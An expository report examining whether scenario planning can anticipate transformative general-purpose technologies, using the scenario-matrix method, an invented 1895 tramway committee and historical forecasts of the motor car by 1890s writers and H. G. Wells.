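# Whether scenario planning can anticipate general-purpose technologies outside current experience

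## What scenario planning is, and what it would mean to anticipate a new technology

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners in a company, ministry or army write a few contrasting accounts of how the world around them might develop, then examine how well their plans would hold up in each. Critics doubt that the method can anticipate technologies that remake an economy, and they cite the motor car and the smartphone. They argue that planners build scenarios from trends and uncertainties they already know, which don't include a technology outside anyone's experience, and that scenario planning will therefore fail in the same way for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The objection is hard to test as stated because "scenario", "anticipate" and "outside current experience" each have more than one meaning.

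### Scenarios and forecasts

Futures researchers use the word "scenario" loosely. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions in the literature. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, examined about 70 scenario studies and assumed that no single definition was correct. In the sense that matters for the dispute, a scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, offered as something that might happen rather than as a prediction. Some scenarios describe only an end state, such as a working day in 2050, while others describe how that state came about.

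A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, by a given time. "Half of all new cars will be electric by 2035" is a forecast. Two descriptions of a country, one in which this has happened and one in which it has not, are a pair of scenarios. Bishop and colleagues report a typology by Börjeson and colleagues that classifies studies by the question they address. Predictive studies address "What will happen?", exploratory studies address "What can happen?", and normative studies start from a target and work out how to reach it. Practitioners often ignore these distinctions, and Bishop and colleagues follow common usage by including forecasting methods in their catalogue of scenario techniques.

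The distinction between forecasts and scenarios is still worth keeping because they fail in different ways. A dated forecast fails if the event has not occurred by that date. A single scenario cannot fail like that, since nobody claimed it would come true. A set of scenarios can fail, however, by leaving out the development that turned out to matter, and this is the failure the critics have in mind.

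Scenario planning means building a small set of contrasting scenarios and testing plans against them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to improve decisions "without trying to predict the future". Besides writing the scenarios, a full project includes scoping the question, collecting information, choosing goals and acting on the result.

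The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began using scenarios in the 1950s. At RAND, Herman Kahn used them to study the consequences of nuclear war. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business in the 1970s, and most corporate practice is based on their work.

Chermack and colleagues summarise an example of such a set. In 2005 a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had long dominated American human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures. In one the centre concentrated on managing programmes, in another it concentrated on excellence in operations, and in the third it became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. The leaders rejected the outward-looking scenarios at a retreat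 in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. The integrator idea still gained support afterwards, and the centre eventually formed alliances with industry. A scenario can therefore include a possibility some time before anyone plans for it, and an exercise whose audience ignores the possibility fails in a different way from one that never included it.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

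This report concerns technologies that economists call general-purpose. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, asked why a few inventions, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, seem to have driven growth across whole economies when most inventions do not. They proposed three criteria for a general-purpose technology.

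Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give three criteria for a general-purpose technology. The first is pervasiveness. Many sectors use the technology as an input because it performs a generic function that many products and processes need. They take this function to be continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and later the electric motor, and binary logic for electronics. The second is technological dynamism, which means that the technology keeps getting cheaper or better at its function, so sectors that once found it too expensive find it worth adopting. The third is innovational complementarity, which means that advances in the technology make it more profitable for its users to invent things of their own, and their inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology.

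Electric motors illustrate all three. They supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing at the turn of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930, while electricity became cheaper and the motors more efficient. Besides saving on power, motors allowed factory owners to invent a new way of organising their factories. In a steam-driven factory, belts and shafts carried power from a central engine, so owners had to group machines close to it according to how much power they drew. With a motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

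Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that an innovation without these properties can still raise productivity, but its effect on growth fades once the market is saturated. A general-purpose technology renews its effect on growth because each improvement leads to further inventions. Failing to anticipate one would therefore be serious for a planner looking 25 years or more ahead, which van Notten and colleagues give as the usual threshold for a long-term scenario.

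Which technologies qualify is partly a matter of judgment. The best-known list, in Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar's book *Economic Transformations* (2005), has 24 technologies, beginning with the domestication of plants and including the motor vehicle, the computer and the internet. The motor vehicle qualifies only under the broader of two definitions. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by the same three economists, separates technologies with many uses across most of the economy, such as electricity, from those that most of the economy uses for one generic purpose. Motor vehicles, which only move things, belong to the second group, along with railways, aeroplanes and the printing press. The economists prefer the broader definition, which includes both groups.

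In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) expressed some doubt about its list of general-purpose technologies. He observed that the list includes cars and ships because they can carry almost anything, but omits the screw, which goes into almost any mechanical construction. He thought the book confused inputs that have many uses, such as electric power, with outputs that have many uses, such as transport. Bekar and colleagues mention scholars who recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, a count that would exclude the motor car.

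The smartphone is a more doubtful case. Its absence from a 2005 list does not settle the question, since Apple did not release the iPhone until 2007. The argument for including it draws on *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*, in which Bresnahan, Davis and Yin (2015) argue that firms recombined existing technologies (portable devices, mobile networks, Wi-Fi, downloadable software) and that this allowed the invention of new general-purpose components, among them the iPhone and its operating system. Developers in many fields could then build applications for a small fraction of the cost of a whole working system, which looks very like innovational complementarity. The argument against including it is that the smartphone can be regarded as a late form of the computer joined to the internet, both of which are already on the list. Bekar and colleagues give this reading some support,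 because they treat a general-purpose technology as a body of knowledge that evolves over decades and warn against arguing over which artefact within it is the real one.

Whether a technology counts as general-purpose matters less here than it might seem to, because a planner who overlooked the smartphone overlooked something large either way. *From General Purpose Technology to Large Technical System* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) notes that general-purpose technologies are only some of the influential ones, and argues that it is premature to call AI general-purpose. *Is generative AI a general purpose technology* (OECD, 2025) is more favourable, finding that generative AI appears, on early evidence, to meet all three criteria.

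### What there is to anticipate

Anticipating a new technology can mean three separate things: foreseeing the device, how far and how fast it will spread, or its consequences. A person who says that nobody anticipated the computer may be denying any one of these.

Foreseeing the device means imagining a machine that does roughly what the later machine did. The description can be vague about how the machine works, as long as it identifies what the machine does.

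Foreseeing how a technology will spread is a different task, and people can fail at it even when the device already exists. Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no obvious moment when it became one. Much of the change in those decades was a fall in cost. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that a kilobit of computer memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent about fifteen years later. At the earlier price, there was little reason to put binary logic into a wristwatch or a washing machine. It was also unclear which activities the technology would suit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg ask who would have thought of the carburetion of a car engine as computing.

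A promising technology may also fail to spread widely. According to Bekar and colleagues, hydrogen fuel cells have many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers had not managed to make them efficient enough for wide adoption. The same economists hold that people recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early but were surprised by how widely the computer and the internet spread.

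Consequences are harder still to foresee, because a general-purpose technology, by definition, has its largest effects through what its users go on to invent. Foreseeing those effects therefore requires foreseeing other people's inventions too. In an example from Bekar and colleagues, the production line made the family car cheap, and the family car helped to create the suburb. Each step needed decisions by people who had no part in the one before. Bresnahan, Davis and Yin say that when a new computing platform begins, the industry does not necessarily know even its main uses.

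People can foresee a consequence of a new technology without foreseeing the device. A city planner might expect cheap personal transport to scatter the population over a wide area without knowing whether the vehicles will run on steam, petrol or electricity. That expectation would be enough for some decisions, such as where to lay water mains.

Success also means different things for forecasts and scenarios. A forecaster anticipates a technology by claiming that it will come or by giving it a probability, while a scenario team does so by including it in at least one scenario, in enough detail to test a plan against.

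### Three ways of being outside current experience

The phrase "outside current experience" covers technologies that stand at very different distances from the planner.

A marginal technology already exists but is rare, costly or regarded as a toy. Electric motors were marginal in American factories around 1900. Any manufacturer could have gone to see one, but nobody had experienced a world in which nearly every factory ran on them.

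An uncombined technology is one whose components exist, but which nobody has yet put together in a widely used product. The printing press before Gutenberg is an example. Mokyr reports that Lipsey and his co-authors call such inventions "use-radical," and that the press relied on principles and ideas that had been around for some time, with the minting of coins as one of its ancestors. A well-informed observer could have known about all the components without thinking of combining them.

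An undiscovered technology depends on a principle that nobody yet knows. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg remark that the transistor could not come before electricity. A planner who lived before anyone understood electric current had no parts to combine into one. Lipsey and his co-authors class X-rays, another example, as "technology-radical", meaning that they had no obvious predecessors and rested on entirely new principles.

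These descriptions depend on the date. The transistor was undiscovered in 1700 and marginal in 1950, when it existed but was hardly used outside the laboratory. A claim that a technology lay outside experience is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose experience and when.

### The critics' argument

With these terms in place, the objection to scenario planning takes the form of an argument with four premises:

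1. Scenario methods only vary what the planners already know.
2. Transformative technologies lie outside what planners know.
3. What lies outside the planners' knowledge cannot be brought in by a better method.
4. A scenario set that omits the decisive technology fails in its purpose.

The conclusion is that scenario planning cannot serve for such technologies.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the scenarios will leave the technology out. Premise 3 rules out the reply that planners could consult more widely or use a cleverer technique, and premise 4 makes the omission count as a failure. The premises are different kinds of claims. Premise 1 is about how scenario teams work, which anyone can check against the manuals and the record. Premise 2 is about whether the technologies that mattered were unknown beforehand, which is a question for historians. Premise 3 is about the limits of what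 anyone can know in advance, which philosophers have discussed the most. Premise 4 depends on what scenarios are for.

The argument's terms must also keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose premise 2 is true because transformative technologies are usually marginal when planners overlook them, and premise 3 is true because no method can supply an undiscovered principle. The conclusion would still not follow, because the two premises would concern different technologies. Premise 4 raises the same problem, since "omits" may refer to the device, its spread or its consequences. The argument succeeds only if all four premises are true under a single sense of "outside what planners know" and a single sense of "omits".

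## How scenarios are built, and where an unfamiliar technology drops out

Practitioners tend to reject premise 1, that scenario methods only vary what the planners already know. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), an overview with examples from climate, energy and law, distinguishes scenarios from forecasts because scenarios "are not extrapolations of the past" but rest on plausible assumptions. The planners still have to get those assumptions from somewhere, so resolving the disagreement requires looking at what they do between posing a question and finishing a set of stories.

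A technology can be left out of the scenarios because nobody mentions it, or because somebody mentions it and the team later drops it. Premise 1 describes only the first case, since a team cannot drop an idea it never had.

### From a question to four storylines

Planners usually build a scenario matrix, crossing two uncertain driving forces to get four scenarios. Bishop and colleagues catalogued 23 variations of scenario technique and found that consultants had made this one so standard that most practitioners did not know how many others there were. In *Teaching scenario planning*, Wright, Cairns and Goodwin explain their own version step by step, with an example from a class.

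The team starts by framing a question. Wright and colleagues, who taught the method at British business schools and used it with companies, prefer a question about one organisation, because they find scenarios about the world at large treat most influences superficially. In their example, six MBA students considered the future, over roughly ten years from 2003, of an organisation that provided health education in Sub-Saharan Africa.

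Next the participants list factors that might affect the answer, prompted by headings such as social, technological, economic, environmental and political. In Wright and colleagues' procedure, each person in turn adds one idea until everyone has run out. The others may ask what an idea means but may not object to it. The six students produced 81 factors, among them debt relief, drug prices, the legitimacy of the government of Zimbabwe and the "availability of wireless technologies at reasonable cost".

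Some of the critics' best evidence concerns this step and comes from people who teach the method. Wright and colleagues report that the standard headings seldom lead to new insights, because participants usually list general points under them that the group already knows well.

The participants then sort the factors into clusters. The students put all 81 on a wall and moved them around for about an hour, until they had eight clusters. Within each cluster, arrows showing cause and effect or order in time had to connect every factor to every other, directly or through intermediate steps. The students named each cluster after a broader issue. They put wireless technology in "Access to Skills and Knowledge", along with falling hardware costs, software licensing, access to secondary and higher education, and whether educated people would stay or emigrate.

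The team places each cluster on a chart according to how much impact it would have on the organisation and how predictable its outcome is. It chooses its axes from the clusters with high impact and low predictability, and writes two plausible outcomes for each axis. The students chose governance within the region and global factors outside it. Governance could be corrupt and unstable or effective and stable. The rest of the world could offer debt relief and fair trade, or lose interest and turn protectionist.

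Before writing, the team checks whether all four pairings of outcomes are viable. If one or two are not, Wright and colleagues conclude that the axes depend on each other and tell the team to replace one. Each pairing then becomes a storyline. In "Open Wound", the students combined bad governance with an indifferent world and described a decade of epidemics, conflict and emigration by teachers and doctors. In "Self Help", they combined stable government with the same indifference and described slow progress. Finally, the organisation tests its strategies against all four storylines.

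Wireless technology was on the students' list from the start, but its cluster did not become an axis and it had little influence on the result. The extracts that Wright and colleagues print from "Open Wound" and "Self Help" do not mention it, although mobile phones spread widely through the region in the decade the scenarios covered. It could still have entered the scenarios later, because Wright and colleagues ask participants to place the outcome of every listed factor in one of the four storylines and let them add new factors at any stage. A technology can therefore appear as a detail in one storyline without helping to distinguish the four futures, and a planner could test a strategy against all four without considering how cheap phones would affect health education.

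Real teams do not always follow the procedure exactly. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works that evaluate scenario planning, summarises a study by van 't Klooster and van Asselt, who sat in on more than 20 meetings of a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The project team consulted stakeholders several times to identify the two most important axes, but the stakeholders largely rejected having only two. Team members then began to describe the axes as scaffolding, useful for running the workshops and removable afterwards. Planners who work like this can bring back something the axes left out, if somebody remembers it.

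### The arithmetic of leaving things out

The procedure discards far more possible futures than it keeps. If each factor has just two outcomes, 81 factors allow 2^81 combinations, or about 2.4 × 10^24. Eight clusters with two outcomes each allow 2^8 = 256, and two axes allow 2^2 = 4.

Each of the four cells in the matrix still covers many futures. Fixing two clusters as axes leaves the other six free to vary, so each cell contains 2^6 = 64 of the 256 combinations, and the writer of the storyline picks one. The choice of axes also narrows the range of futures considered. Eight clusters form 28 possible pairs, and each cluster appears in only seven of them. The students drew one of the 21 possible matrices that do not use "Access to Skills and Knowledge" as an axis.

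RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) similarly objects that traditional methods such as narratives and scenario analysis fail to address the many plausible long-term futures, and it proposes a quantitative approach that relies on modern computers. Morphological analysis is a less drastic remedy. Bishop and colleagues describe the matrix as a special case of this technique, which allows any number of uncertainties and any number of outcomes for each. Five uncertainties with three outcomes each yield 3^5 = 243 starting points for a story.

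Examining more combinations does not help when a factor is missing from the list. If the missing technology is factor 82, with the outcomes "arrives" and "does not arrive", the full set has 2^82 combinations, and the technology arrives in half of them. The team can form only 2^81 combinations from its own list, and a computer could examine them all without finding one that specifies the technology's arrival. A storyteller could in theory add the technology while writing, but will leave it out if they have not thought of it.

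### An invented exercise from 1895

In an invented example, a tramway company in a large European city appoints a committee in 1895 to plan for 1920. The committee uses the matrix procedure, although it would not be developed for about another eighty years. A few petrol cars already run on European roads, so the motor car is a marginal technology.

The committee could exclude the car with its opening question. If it asks how many horses and how many miles of track the company will need, a member who has read about motor cars has no reason to mention them, because the company does not intend to buy any. A broader question, such as how people will travel around the city in 1920, would give that member a reason to mention cars.

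Suppose the committee asks the broader question. Its members list what they deal with every week: the price of oats, the cost of electric current, drivers' wages, sickness among the horses, new suburbs, the city council's wish to buy the tramways, and the fashion for bicycles. If nobody thinks of motor cars, premise 1 describes the failure exactly. But one member who reads the newspapers would be enough to get "horseless carriages" onto the wall, since objections aren't allowed at this stage.

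When the members form clusters, they put horseless carriages with bicycles and hired cabs under "private conveyances". In later discussions of that cluster, they think mostly about bicycles and cabs, because these are what they see in the street.

The ranking is a greater danger. Cars in 1895 cost far more than a clerk could afford, and they broke down. A committee that judged the car as it stood would give it a low impact. It might also decide that the outcome was easy to predict, assuming that cars would remain toys for the rich. Either judgment would take the cluster out of the high-impact, high-uncertainty corner of the chart, where the committee picks its axes. It would pick the pace of electrification and the ownership of the tramways instead, and write four sensible scenarios about trams. The committee would know that the car existed but misjudge how far it would spread.

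A member who insists on using the car as an axis faces another obstacle. Suppose the outcomes on that axis are "motor cars common" and "motor cars rare", and the other axis is whether the city rebuilds its streets for fast traffic. Common cars on unimproved streets seem absurd to the committee, because nobody would buy a fast vehicle with nowhere to drive fast. Rebuilt streets with hardly any cars seem a waste of public money. Since the committee judges two of the four pairings unviable, the rule requires it to replace an axis, and it drops the car. But it has assumed that good streets must come before cars, when people might instead buy cars first and then demand better streets.

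The scenario-planning tradition that began at Shell requires each scenario to be consistent and to follow a clear chain of causes. Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, argue that these requirements may make it hard to handle trends that run alongside their own countertrends, as well as trends that nobody thought of beforehand. An example of the first is a city where horse traffic and motor traffic both grow for twenty years. According to the European Environment Agency's summary of their argument, the conventional approach systematically excludes surprising or paradoxical developments as inconsistent or logically impossible. The agency adds that judgments of inconsistency can be highly subjective.

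Requiring consistency is still reasonable. *Polyscene* (2026) lists it among the standard criteria for a scenario, along with plausibility and relevance to the decision, and a story that contradicts itself would not help anyone test a plan. The error is to treat a belief about how the world works now as a rule of logic. Software can multiply that error. Bishop and colleagues describe MORPHOL, a program that removes every combination its users have marked as impossible. With two outcomes per factor, marking a single pairing as impossible removes a quarter of all combinations, or 64 of the 256 that eight clusters allow. A tramway committee that entered its belief about streets and cars would lose all 64.

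### Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection

Wright and colleagues at least try to steer participants away from familiar trends. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's very influential *The Year 2000* (1967) explicitly started from such trends. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, cite it as a famous example of futures studies turning from weapons and national security to society as a whole.

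Kahn and Wiener began with long-term trends that they expected to continue, including economic growth, urbanisation and the accumulation of scientific knowledge. They extended these trends into a "surprise-free projection", a future in which nothing happens that would surprise someone who already believed in the trends. They used it to describe a "standard world", a fairly detailed picture of politics and economic life at the end of the century. They then wrote "canonical variations" on the standard world, in which countries were more integrated, more inward-looking or in greater disarray.

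This comes close to what the critics have in mind, since Kahn and Wiener chose the trends first and got their alternatives by modifying the result. Their approach did include new technology. The growth of scientific and technical knowledge was still among the 15 trends that Kahn, according to Bishop and colleagues, claimed in 1979 had driven most of human history. Anyone who extends that trend assumes a steady flow of inventions without identifying any. Kahn and Wiener also named a hundred specific innovations that they thought likely by 2000, which later researchers have scored. But their variations differ mainly in international politics, so a reader could not use them to compare a future in which some new machine spread everywhere with one in which it failed.

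Kahn did not expect the surprise-free projection to come true. Bishop and colleagues attribute to him the remark "The most likely future isn't." He meant that even the most likely course of events will probably not occur in full. A surprise-free scenario can still serve as a baseline. Shell's planners had one in their 1972 exercise, and *Polyscene* describes that scenario as the future in which nothing disturbs present trends.

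Extrapolation also has merit. Bishop and colleagues rank it as the most common scenario technique after plain judgment, and they observe that the world of 2007 resembled that of the 1950s more than futurists had expected. Most trends describe most of the future reasonably well. The exceptions they mention are nuclear power, spaceflight, mobile phones and the internet, so extrapolation seems least dependable for unfamiliar technologies.

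### What reviewers found in finished scenarios

A procedure that permits new ideas may still produce few of them. Frances O'Brien looked back on 15 years of teaching scenario planning at Warwick Business School, to more than 1,000 participants. Wright and colleagues summarise the five pitfalls that she described in 2004:

- Participants kept choosing the same economic uncertainties, such as exchange rates and interest rates.
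- Many of them wrote scenarios that were simply optimistic or pessimistic.
- They concentrated on whatever was prominent in the news, terrorism for example, a habit that O'Brien called "future myopia".
- They carried over assumptions from their own lives without noticing, for instance that there would be no war.
- They presented their scenarios in an unimaginative way.

The first four of these support premise 1, and the last has no bearing on it. Those four describe people who were free to imagine but mostly rearranged what was already on their minds. O'Brien concluded that the resulting scenarios were predictable, rather narrow and unlikely to engage their audience.

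The participants had used an early version of O'Brien's method, though, and she got better results after changing it. In the revised version, each person brainstormed alone before the group clustered the ideas, and O'Brien asked for at least 40 uncertain factors. She found that this gave a more diverse set of factors and that unchallenging themes came up less often. Wright and colleagues think her version still constrains people because it makes them decide too early which factors are uncertain. Both agree that how a teacher runs the exercise affects how familiar its contents are. O'Brien also thought a teacher can acknowledge the participants' world-views and experience but cannot control them.

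Professional analysts fell back on the news much as students did. The US Commission on National Security, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, reviewed 20 scenario studies of American security in an addendum to its report *New World Coming* (1999). According to the European Environment Agency's summary, all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely considered possibilities that could produce startling new behaviour. Five of the studies followed Shell's methodology very closely and six used variants of it. The other nine had the same fault, so the Shell procedure cannot be the whole explanation.

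The Commission's main report warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States two years before those of September 2001. This suggests that analysts can take seriously a possibility that most of their colleagues have neglected. It does not show that a team can include something outside its knowledge, because terrorism was already known in 1999.

*The Future Shocks* (2005), by Philip van Notten and co-authors, compared how 22 scenario studies treated discontinuities. It classified the studies with a typology that van Notten and colleagues had published in 2003. According to the European Environment Agency, eleven of the studies did not address discontinuity at all. Of the eleven that did, seven were exploratory exercises meant to raise awareness, and four were meant to help their audience identify where the future could be influenced.

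The studies differed much more sharply by method. Of the eleven that included a discontinuity, ten took an intuitive approach, which relies on group discussion and qualitative knowledge, and one took a formal approach. No study in the sample that used a model included a discontinuity. Twenty-two studies are too few to establish a rate for the whole field, but the lack of discontinuities in the model-based studies is what one would expect from the way models work.

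In a simple model of the kind Bishop and colleagues describe, one quantity depends on another through an equation such as Y = a + bX, and the modeller estimates b from the historical relationship between the two. The committee in the invented city might model its horses (Y) as a fixed proportion of its inhabitants (X), with a equal to zero. At one horse for every 20 people, a population that grows to 600,000 by 1920 will need 30,000 horses. The committee can make other scenarios by varying b. One horse for every 25 people gives 24,000 horses, and one for every 15 gives 40,000. All of these scenarios assume that the city still relies on horses. A modeller can also change the model's structure, for example by adding a variable for motor cars, but somebody must first have thought of motor cars and decided how they affect the demand for horses.

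Scenarios of global environmental change rely heavily on models, and *The Future Shocks* does not seem to have changed how they are built. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) finds a "continuity bias" in this work, a preference for smooth change over breaks in social or environmental structure. One of its examples is the set of emissions scenarios published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. When researchers later designed a new generation of climate scenarios, some of them called for discontinuities, including faster technological change than expected. According to *Global Discontinuity*, these calls went largely unheeded.

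The paper proposes four causes for the bias. Many researchers assume that the world develops gradually, or that surprises will average out in the long run. Scientific caution discourages speculation. Governments that take part in an assessment have to agree on its contents, which favours scenarios that offend nobody. Modellers favour continuous equations because they are mathematically convenient, and they calibrate their models on the past. Only the first cause is about what planners believe. The other three would lead a team to leave out a break that some of its members had considered, and in the IPCC's case the exclusion was deliberate. Premise 1 attributes these omissions to ignorance, but they partly result from institutions and tools.

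*Global Discontinuity* also names an exception, the three kinds of scenario for the twenty-first century that the Global Scenario Group wrote in the 1990s. "Conventional Worlds" kept the basic structure of society, "Barbarization" described social and environmental breakdown, and "Great Transitions" described a move to a flourishing and sustainable civilisation. Other researchers have since used these types to classify their own scenarios, though according to the paper they mostly diluted the types.

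This diagnosis is less firm than van Notten's count, because the authors say they identified the four causes from their collective experience. They also acknowledge, in answer to reviewers, that they paid little attention to scenarios in business and the military, where planners may consider surprises more often. That limitation matters for premise 1, because the matrix method is primarily a business method.

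Researchers who build scenarios by formal methods have begun to include sudden disruptions. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) uses a cross-impact matrix, a table of how each development would promote or hinder the others. Analysts apply the table period after period to obtain a pathway instead of a single end state. The paper cites evidence from energy research that narrow sets of scenarios can miss important outcomes. It adds disruptive drivers to the matrix procedure and distinguishes four types of scenario, one of which follows the effects of a strong disturbance lasting a single period. Such a disturbance can push the system off its usual course even if the analysts have no particular cause in mind, but they still have to specify which parts of the system it would affect.

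### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is false in general if it means that scenario planners only extend existing trends, since half of van Notten's sample included a discontinuity. But a discontinuity can be something familiar, such as a world war, a financial collapse or a pandemic. The reported figures do not include how many of the eleven studies contained a new technology, so we cannot tell from them whether scenario teams go beyond what they know.

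Premise 1 could also mean that a scenario contains only things that somebody on the team had thought of. That is true, but it is equally true of novels, forecasts and engineering plans. The critics need a claim between these two readings, namely that teams stay with what is familiar and already taken seriously. O'Brien's students and the Commission's 20 studies support this as a description of what usually happens. The record does not support the word "only" in the premise, because some teams did better and O'Brien's participants improved when she changed the exercise.

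A marginal technology is more likely to drop out after it has been listed than before. One participant who knows of it can put it on the list, but the team may then rank it low because of its present cost and performance, or reject a scenario in which it is common as inconsistent.

Critics overlook an advantage of the procedure for a technology whose components exist but have not yet been combined. Participants list the components as separate factors and then look for links between them. Around 2003, the six students grouped cheap wireless, falling hardware costs and software licensing in one cluster, which brought together several ingredients of the smartphone. But they were thinking about education, and the instructions did not include asking what product someone might make from these components.

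Premise 1 is strongest for undiscovered technologies. No participant can list a principle that nobody yet knows, and no ranking or combination of the other factors will supply it. But not every scenario method starts from a list of existing factors. Bishop and colleagues describe an exercise that John Anderson developed at NASA, in which engineers imagined a mission that current technology could not achieve, such as a one-day trip to Jupiter. They assumed the trip had taken place, asked what technologies it would have required, then asked what each of those would have required, and continued until they reached the present. A team can use this method to include a capability that nobody knows how to achieve, as long as someone thinks of the capability.

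## What people foresaw of the motor car

Critics cite the motor car in support of premise 2, that transformative technologies lie outside what planners know. Scenario planning did not exist in 1900, so the car cannot count as one of its failures. But the car can still test the kind of reasoning that critics attribute to scenario planners, because in the 1890s, when it was a marginal technology, some writers tried to predict the future from trends they could already see.

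### How many cars there were to see

Karl Benz patented a petrol car in Germany in 1886, but cars stayed rare for the rest of the century. American registrations suggest how little evidence the early forecasters had. The official series, in the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997), begins with 8,000 automobiles in 1900. Scientific American puts the population that year at 76 million, so there was one car for every 9,500 people. The series has no figure for 1895, when there were certainly fewer cars. The number rose to 77,400 in 1905, and Cain, in *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type*, gives 458,400 for 1910. By 1920 Americans had about eight million cars.

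Anyone who extended this trend would have exaggerated the car's importance rather than missed it. Car registrations multiplied by 9.7 between 1900 and 1905. At that rate, there would have been about 750,000 cars in 1910 and about 70 million in 1920, almost nine times the real number. A trend can therefore point towards a new technology if somebody counts the new machines as well as the old ones. Forecasters in the 1890s had no such figures and relied on news reports and their own ideas about what people would want.

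### The essays of 1892

Late in 1892 the American Press Association, which supplied articles to newspapers, asked 74 prominent Americans what life would be like in the 1990s. It wanted to build interest in the Chicago world's fair. According to *Fair of the Future* (2024), newspapers ran the essays in early 1893, and the contributors included the politician William Jennings Bryan and the industrialist George Westinghouse.

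*Don't Blame the Future* (2023), a light-hearted history of transport forecasts from the Federal Highway Administration, concludes that none of these experts predicted the future of the automobile "even remotely". Reviewers of a 1992 reprint largely agreed. According to American Heritage's *Predicting the Present* (2025), not one contributor seemed to know that the petrol car existed. The physicist Paul Craig, in the American Physical Society's *Today Then* (1995), noted that the predictions also left out road systems.

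The verdict is too harsh, because the Federal Highway Administration's own list of the predictions includes electric carriages that replace horses. American Heritage identifies the forecaster as Charles Foster, then Secretary of the Treasury. Foster reasoned that electricity would become far cheaper and lead to "electrical carriages to take the place of horses", along with lifts, household conveniences and machinery of all sorts. He correctly predicted that motor vehicles would replace horses, though not which motor most of them would use in the century he was describing. He gave them only a few words and was more interested in electric railways, which he thought would carry people from New York to Chicago in seven or eight hours.

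Other contributors foresaw part of what the car would do but expected a different machine to do it. John Ingalls, a former senator from Kansas, predicted that a citizen would call for his dirigible as casually as he now called for his buggy. He imagined a private vehicle, available on demand, that would make the railway obsolete. The electrical engineer John Carty thought trolley railways might relieve the overcrowding of cities and give country people some of the recreation they lacked, both of which cars later did.

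The other contributors' silence about the car is weak evidence of what they foresaw. The labour leader Terence Powderly, in *Prediction of What the World Would Look Like in 100 Years*, recalled that the Association had limited him to 600 words. American Heritage reports that most contributors chose only one or two topics from a long list of suggestions, so many would not have been thinking about transport at all. Those who wrote about it mostly expected bigger and faster trains. Westinghouse, who made railway brakes, instead argued for trains running at a steady 40 miles an hour, because faster ones would be dangerous and too expensive to run. As the critics would predict, these well-informed people were extending the technology they knew.

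### Two forecasts from 1899 and 1900

*The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, an unsigned newspaper article of 24 August 1899, described a new Automobile Club of America, a planned race between French and American cars, and a contract to build 4,200 electric vehicles for more than eight million dollars. That order equalled more than half the number of cars registered in the country a year later.

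The author predicted that once the horseless age was under way, "every man will have his own automobile". The author gave no date and did not explain how every man would pay for one. An electric cab cost about $1,500 to build, and the more elegant private vehicles cost thousands. The author stressed the low running cost of sixty cents for a charge of electricity.

The article also predicted a chain of consequences, most of which depended on the electric motor. Drivers would recharge at coin-operated plugs in the street and at power stations along country roads. Electric vehicles on rubber tyres would be nearly silent. Without horseshoes and metal wheels to wear down the surface, cities could pave every street with asphalt, and without horses the streets would be clean. City people would no longer need to go to the country for rest and quiet. Petrol engines beat electric motors in the following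 decades, and cities did not become quiet. The author foresaw the motor car and its spread but expected it to make people content to stay in the city, when it did more to help them leave.

In December 1900, the *Ladies' Home Journal* published John Elfreth Watkins Jr.'s predictions for the next hundred years. According to the text in the Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900*, Watkins expected automobiles to become cheaper than horses were in his own day and to replace every kind of horse-drawn vehicle, making a horse in harness as rare as an ox in a yoke. He also expected city workers to live in the suburbs, but he did not connect this with the car. He pictured them reaching the office in a few minutes for a penny fare, presumably by public transport.

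### Wells on roads and cities

H. G. Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, did connect them. The book first came out in 1901, when the United States had fewer than 15,000 cars. Wells set out to describe the new century by reasoning from "the trend of present forces". Although he was already famous for his scientific romances, he chose not to write this book as fiction because a story "permits of no open alternatives". The book was still a forecast rather than a set of scenarios, although he allowed for alternatives on some points.

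Wells began by asking why people travelled by rail. Steam had been a toy for two thousand years, he argued, until English coal mines needed pumps. Engineers improved the pumping engine for a century and then put it on wheels. It was too heavy for ordinary roads, so they ran it on the tramways that already carried heavy goods and kept the track to the width of a horse-drawn cart. He concluded that the railway was the result of accidents, and that travellers would prefer a vehicle that could take them from door to door on ordinary roads and use special roads for speed.

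That vehicle needed a light, quiet engine. Wells considered the motors of his day clumsy and foul-smelling, but he expected a solution soon because so many inventors were working on them. He thought the new engine might be an "explosive" one burning gas or petroleum, or might run on a portable substance that people could recharge with electricity from wind or water power. He expected either kind to begin to end the age of coal and steam.

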